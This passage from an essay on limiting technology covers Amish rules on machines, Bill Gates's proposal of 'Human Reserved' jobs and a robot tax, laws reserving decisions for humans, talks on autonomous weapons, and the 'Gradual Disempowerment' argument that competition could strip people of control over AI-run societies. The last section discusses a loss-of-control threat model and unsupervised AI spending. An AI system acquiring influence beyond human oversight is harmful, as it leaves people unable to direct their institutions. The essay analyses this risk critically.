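These rules restrict who owns a technology, where it is kept and what people do with it, and few ban a machine entirely. A district that treated AI agents the same way might let an accountant in town use one for members' tax returns but forbid members to have one at home. The writer Kevin Kelly says districts sometimes let one member try a device while the others watch its effect on his family, then make him give it up if they dislike the effect. This is close to what Collingridge recommended, because the district can reverse a mistake while only one household depends on the device.

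Most people who grow up Amish seem to find the limits on technology bearable. The large majority of young adults choose baptism and stay, and the population doubles about every 20 years. Neighbours do some of the work that machines would have done, such as building a barn together in a day, and they help pay one another's hospital bills. But a member who breaks the rules after baptism may be shunned, so the community's ability to refuse technology depends partly on limiting its members' freedom.

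The Amish also rely heavily on people who have not refused. They hire outsiders to drive them, buy engines made in modern factories, go to ordinary hospitals and sell furniture to customers who arrive by car. The United States defends them and has made exceptions for them. Congress exempted self-employed Amish from Social Security in 1965, and in 1972 the Supreme Court let Amish children leave school after the eighth grade. Other people's cars still kill Amish people riding in buggies.

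The Amish are strong evidence that a community inside a rich and tolerant country can refuse some technologies, but much weaker evidence that a whole country can. They rely on outsiders for drivers and hospitals, and a whole country would have to get such services from abroad, as Italy got electricity from France.

### Work that only people may do

A larger society can copy part of this method by leaving agents legal in general but keeping them out of particular jobs. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates proposed this in *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (August 2026). He called such work "Human Reserved" and compared it to a nature reserve, where people could build roads but choose not to because they would lose too much.

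Bill Gates's father died of Alzheimer's disease in 2020, after professional carers had looked after him around the clock. The Free Press Journal's *Bill Gates Calls For 'Human Reserved' Jobs* quotes Gates's view that no robot "could or should have done it." He also thinks a robot shouldn't tell a patient she has an incurable disease, although he sees no technical reason why it couldn't. Redmond Channel Partner's *Bill Gates' Take on Jobs and AI* (2026) notes that this differs from the usual case for human oversight, which relies on machines making mistakes and so gets weaker as they improve. In this respect, Gates's proposal to reserve some jobs for humans resembles Weizenbaum's claim that some decisions should stay with people even if a computer would get them right.

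In an interview for Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), Gates distinguished between reserving some jobs for people permanently and temporarily protecting workers who can't realistically change careers, such as factory workers near retirement. He mentioned child care and jury service as things people are clearly better suited for. He wouldn't completely ban AI from education and health care, where a protected profession could use it to do better work. His highest estimate of the share of jobs a society could reserve at first was 40 percent, "in a very extreme form".

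Gates does not support the opt-out thesis for AI as a whole. According to Gulf News' *Bill Gates warns AI could permanently wipe out jobs*, he would probably back a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide, but he doesn't expect one to succeed because companies and countries have too much to gain. He therefore more or less accepts that AI will keep advancing, but refuses some of its uses. This is consistent because a government has far more say over who works in its nursing homes than over what AI a foreign laboratory trains.

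Axios asks how a country could protect jobs that foreign competitors automate. The problem is smaller for the permanent reserve than for the temporary one, because a country can't import child care or a jury but can easily import chairs from a factory without workers. To protect its chair-makers, it would also need tariffs or subsidies. Attitudes also differ between countries. Redmond Channel Partner reports that Gates gave the example of Japan, which has too few young carers and might welcome robots in jobs that other societies would keep for people.

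Gates would also tax robots and AI tokens, the units in which companies measure and sell the output of language models. In the earlier example, a 10-euro tax would raise the automated brokers' costs from 80 to 90 euros. Those brokers could no longer charge 90 at a profit, so the broker with human staff would have a much better chance of surviving. The tax doesn't forbid anything, so firms using agents would still outcompete others wherever the agents saved more than the tax cost. Gates accepts that this makes the economy less efficient and thinks a richer society can afford it.

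### Decisions that the law keeps for people

Some laws already reserve certain decisions for humans. Under the EU's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, another law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even when a contract or consent allows the automated decision, the person can demand that a human review it.

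In 2026, California similarly banned employers from firing people solely on an AI system's decision. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill on automated management the year before. Workers there don't have to find an employer that avoids AI to have a human involved in a decision to fire them.

Both rules forbid a level of autonomy in one kind of decision and let AI systems do the rest of the work. Their weak point is the word "alone", or "solely". A manager who approves 200 dismissals in an hour spends 18 seconds on each, which is hard to call a human decision. European courts have begun to look at what the human actually does. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic role when the company cut off drivers its software suspected of fraud, so the drivers could rely on the European right. The same year, the EU's highest court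 ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

Reserving decisions to people is much harder in war. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Governments have discussed them at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014 but have not produced a binding treaty. The drafts combine refusal with design, because they would prohibit weapons that can't be used in line with the laws of war and require human judgement and control over the others. The UN Secretary-General asked for a binding treaty by 2026, and in late 2025 more than 150 states voted in the General Assembly to continue the work. The United States and Russia voted against. The Geneva group decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement, and it was due to report to a review conference in November 2026.

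A country that gives up autonomous weapons can still use remotely piloted ones. But enemies can jam a remotely piloted drone's radio link, so drones that can finish an attack by themselves have an advantage. The country also remains exposed to other states' autonomous weapons. Reserving decisions for humans therefore works best where those who might ignore the rule can't undercut or attack those who follow it.

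### Gradual disempowerment

Even reserves that no foreign rival threatens may not last. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power, because competition would wear away each attempt to keep people involved. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present.
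2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because nothing works without human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, institutions have less need to keep people content.
4. Firms and states that insist on human involvement lose ground to those that don't.
5. The winners use their wealth to change laws and opinions in their favour, which makes the next refusal harder.
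6. Eventually people can no longer direct what their societies do, and may not even be able to secure their basic needs.

In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 percent of the economy for over a century, and consumers' spending makes up about 70 percent. If machines did most of the work, the money people now earn from work would have to come from property or the state. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil, which needs its citizens' work less and so has less reason to listen to them. Supporting everyone from public funds would protect people's incomes but make them more dependent on the government.

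Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace, which could undermine laws that reserve work for humans. Suppose a government reserves the diagnosis of cancer for doctors, but students doubt that the rule will last and choose other careers. Twenty years later there may be too few doctors to do the work, and the government will have to allow AI to do it. People therefore have to keep believing for decades that the rule will last, which is hard to ensure when the next parliament can repeal it.

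Jedlička objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalls, or governments halt it, the pressure on those who resist stops growing. He also complains that these scenarios leave out strikes and elections. This is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice what was happening and stop it. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence both governments and public opinion, which explains why resistance might fail but doesn't show that it has to.

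Laws have also changed what firms compete on in the past. Factories that employed children had cheaper labour, yet the industrial countries banned child labour and grew richer. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the workers who demanded such laws could shut the factories by striking, and that people replaced by AI could not. So the disagreement is largely about whether people can still get such laws by voting when nobody needs their work.

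Retired people are some evidence that people can keep political influence without working, since most of them no longer work and politicians court them for their votes. But they live in countries that still need everyone else's labour. Norway is perhaps a better case. It was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one while earning enormous sums from oil and gas. This suggests that institutions can survive when a government no longer depends on its taxpayers, if people build them beforehand.

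Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. They want governments to start by measuring it, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy, how many major company decisions are made mainly by AI systems, and how much money these systems spend without supervision. These figures would show any decline in human influence while there was still time to act.

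If their argument is right, the most important jobs to reserve for people are those whose holders can limit a government by refusing to cooperate, rather than the ones Gates chose. A human carer may be kinder than a robot, but carers don't provide this check. A government that needs thousands of police officers has to worry that they will refuse to fire on a crowd, and judges and senior officials limit it in the same way. A country could reserve all of these government posts without losing much to foreign competitors. Soldiers can refuse orders too, but their jobs are the hardest to reserve because the country may have to fight one that has replaced its soldiers.
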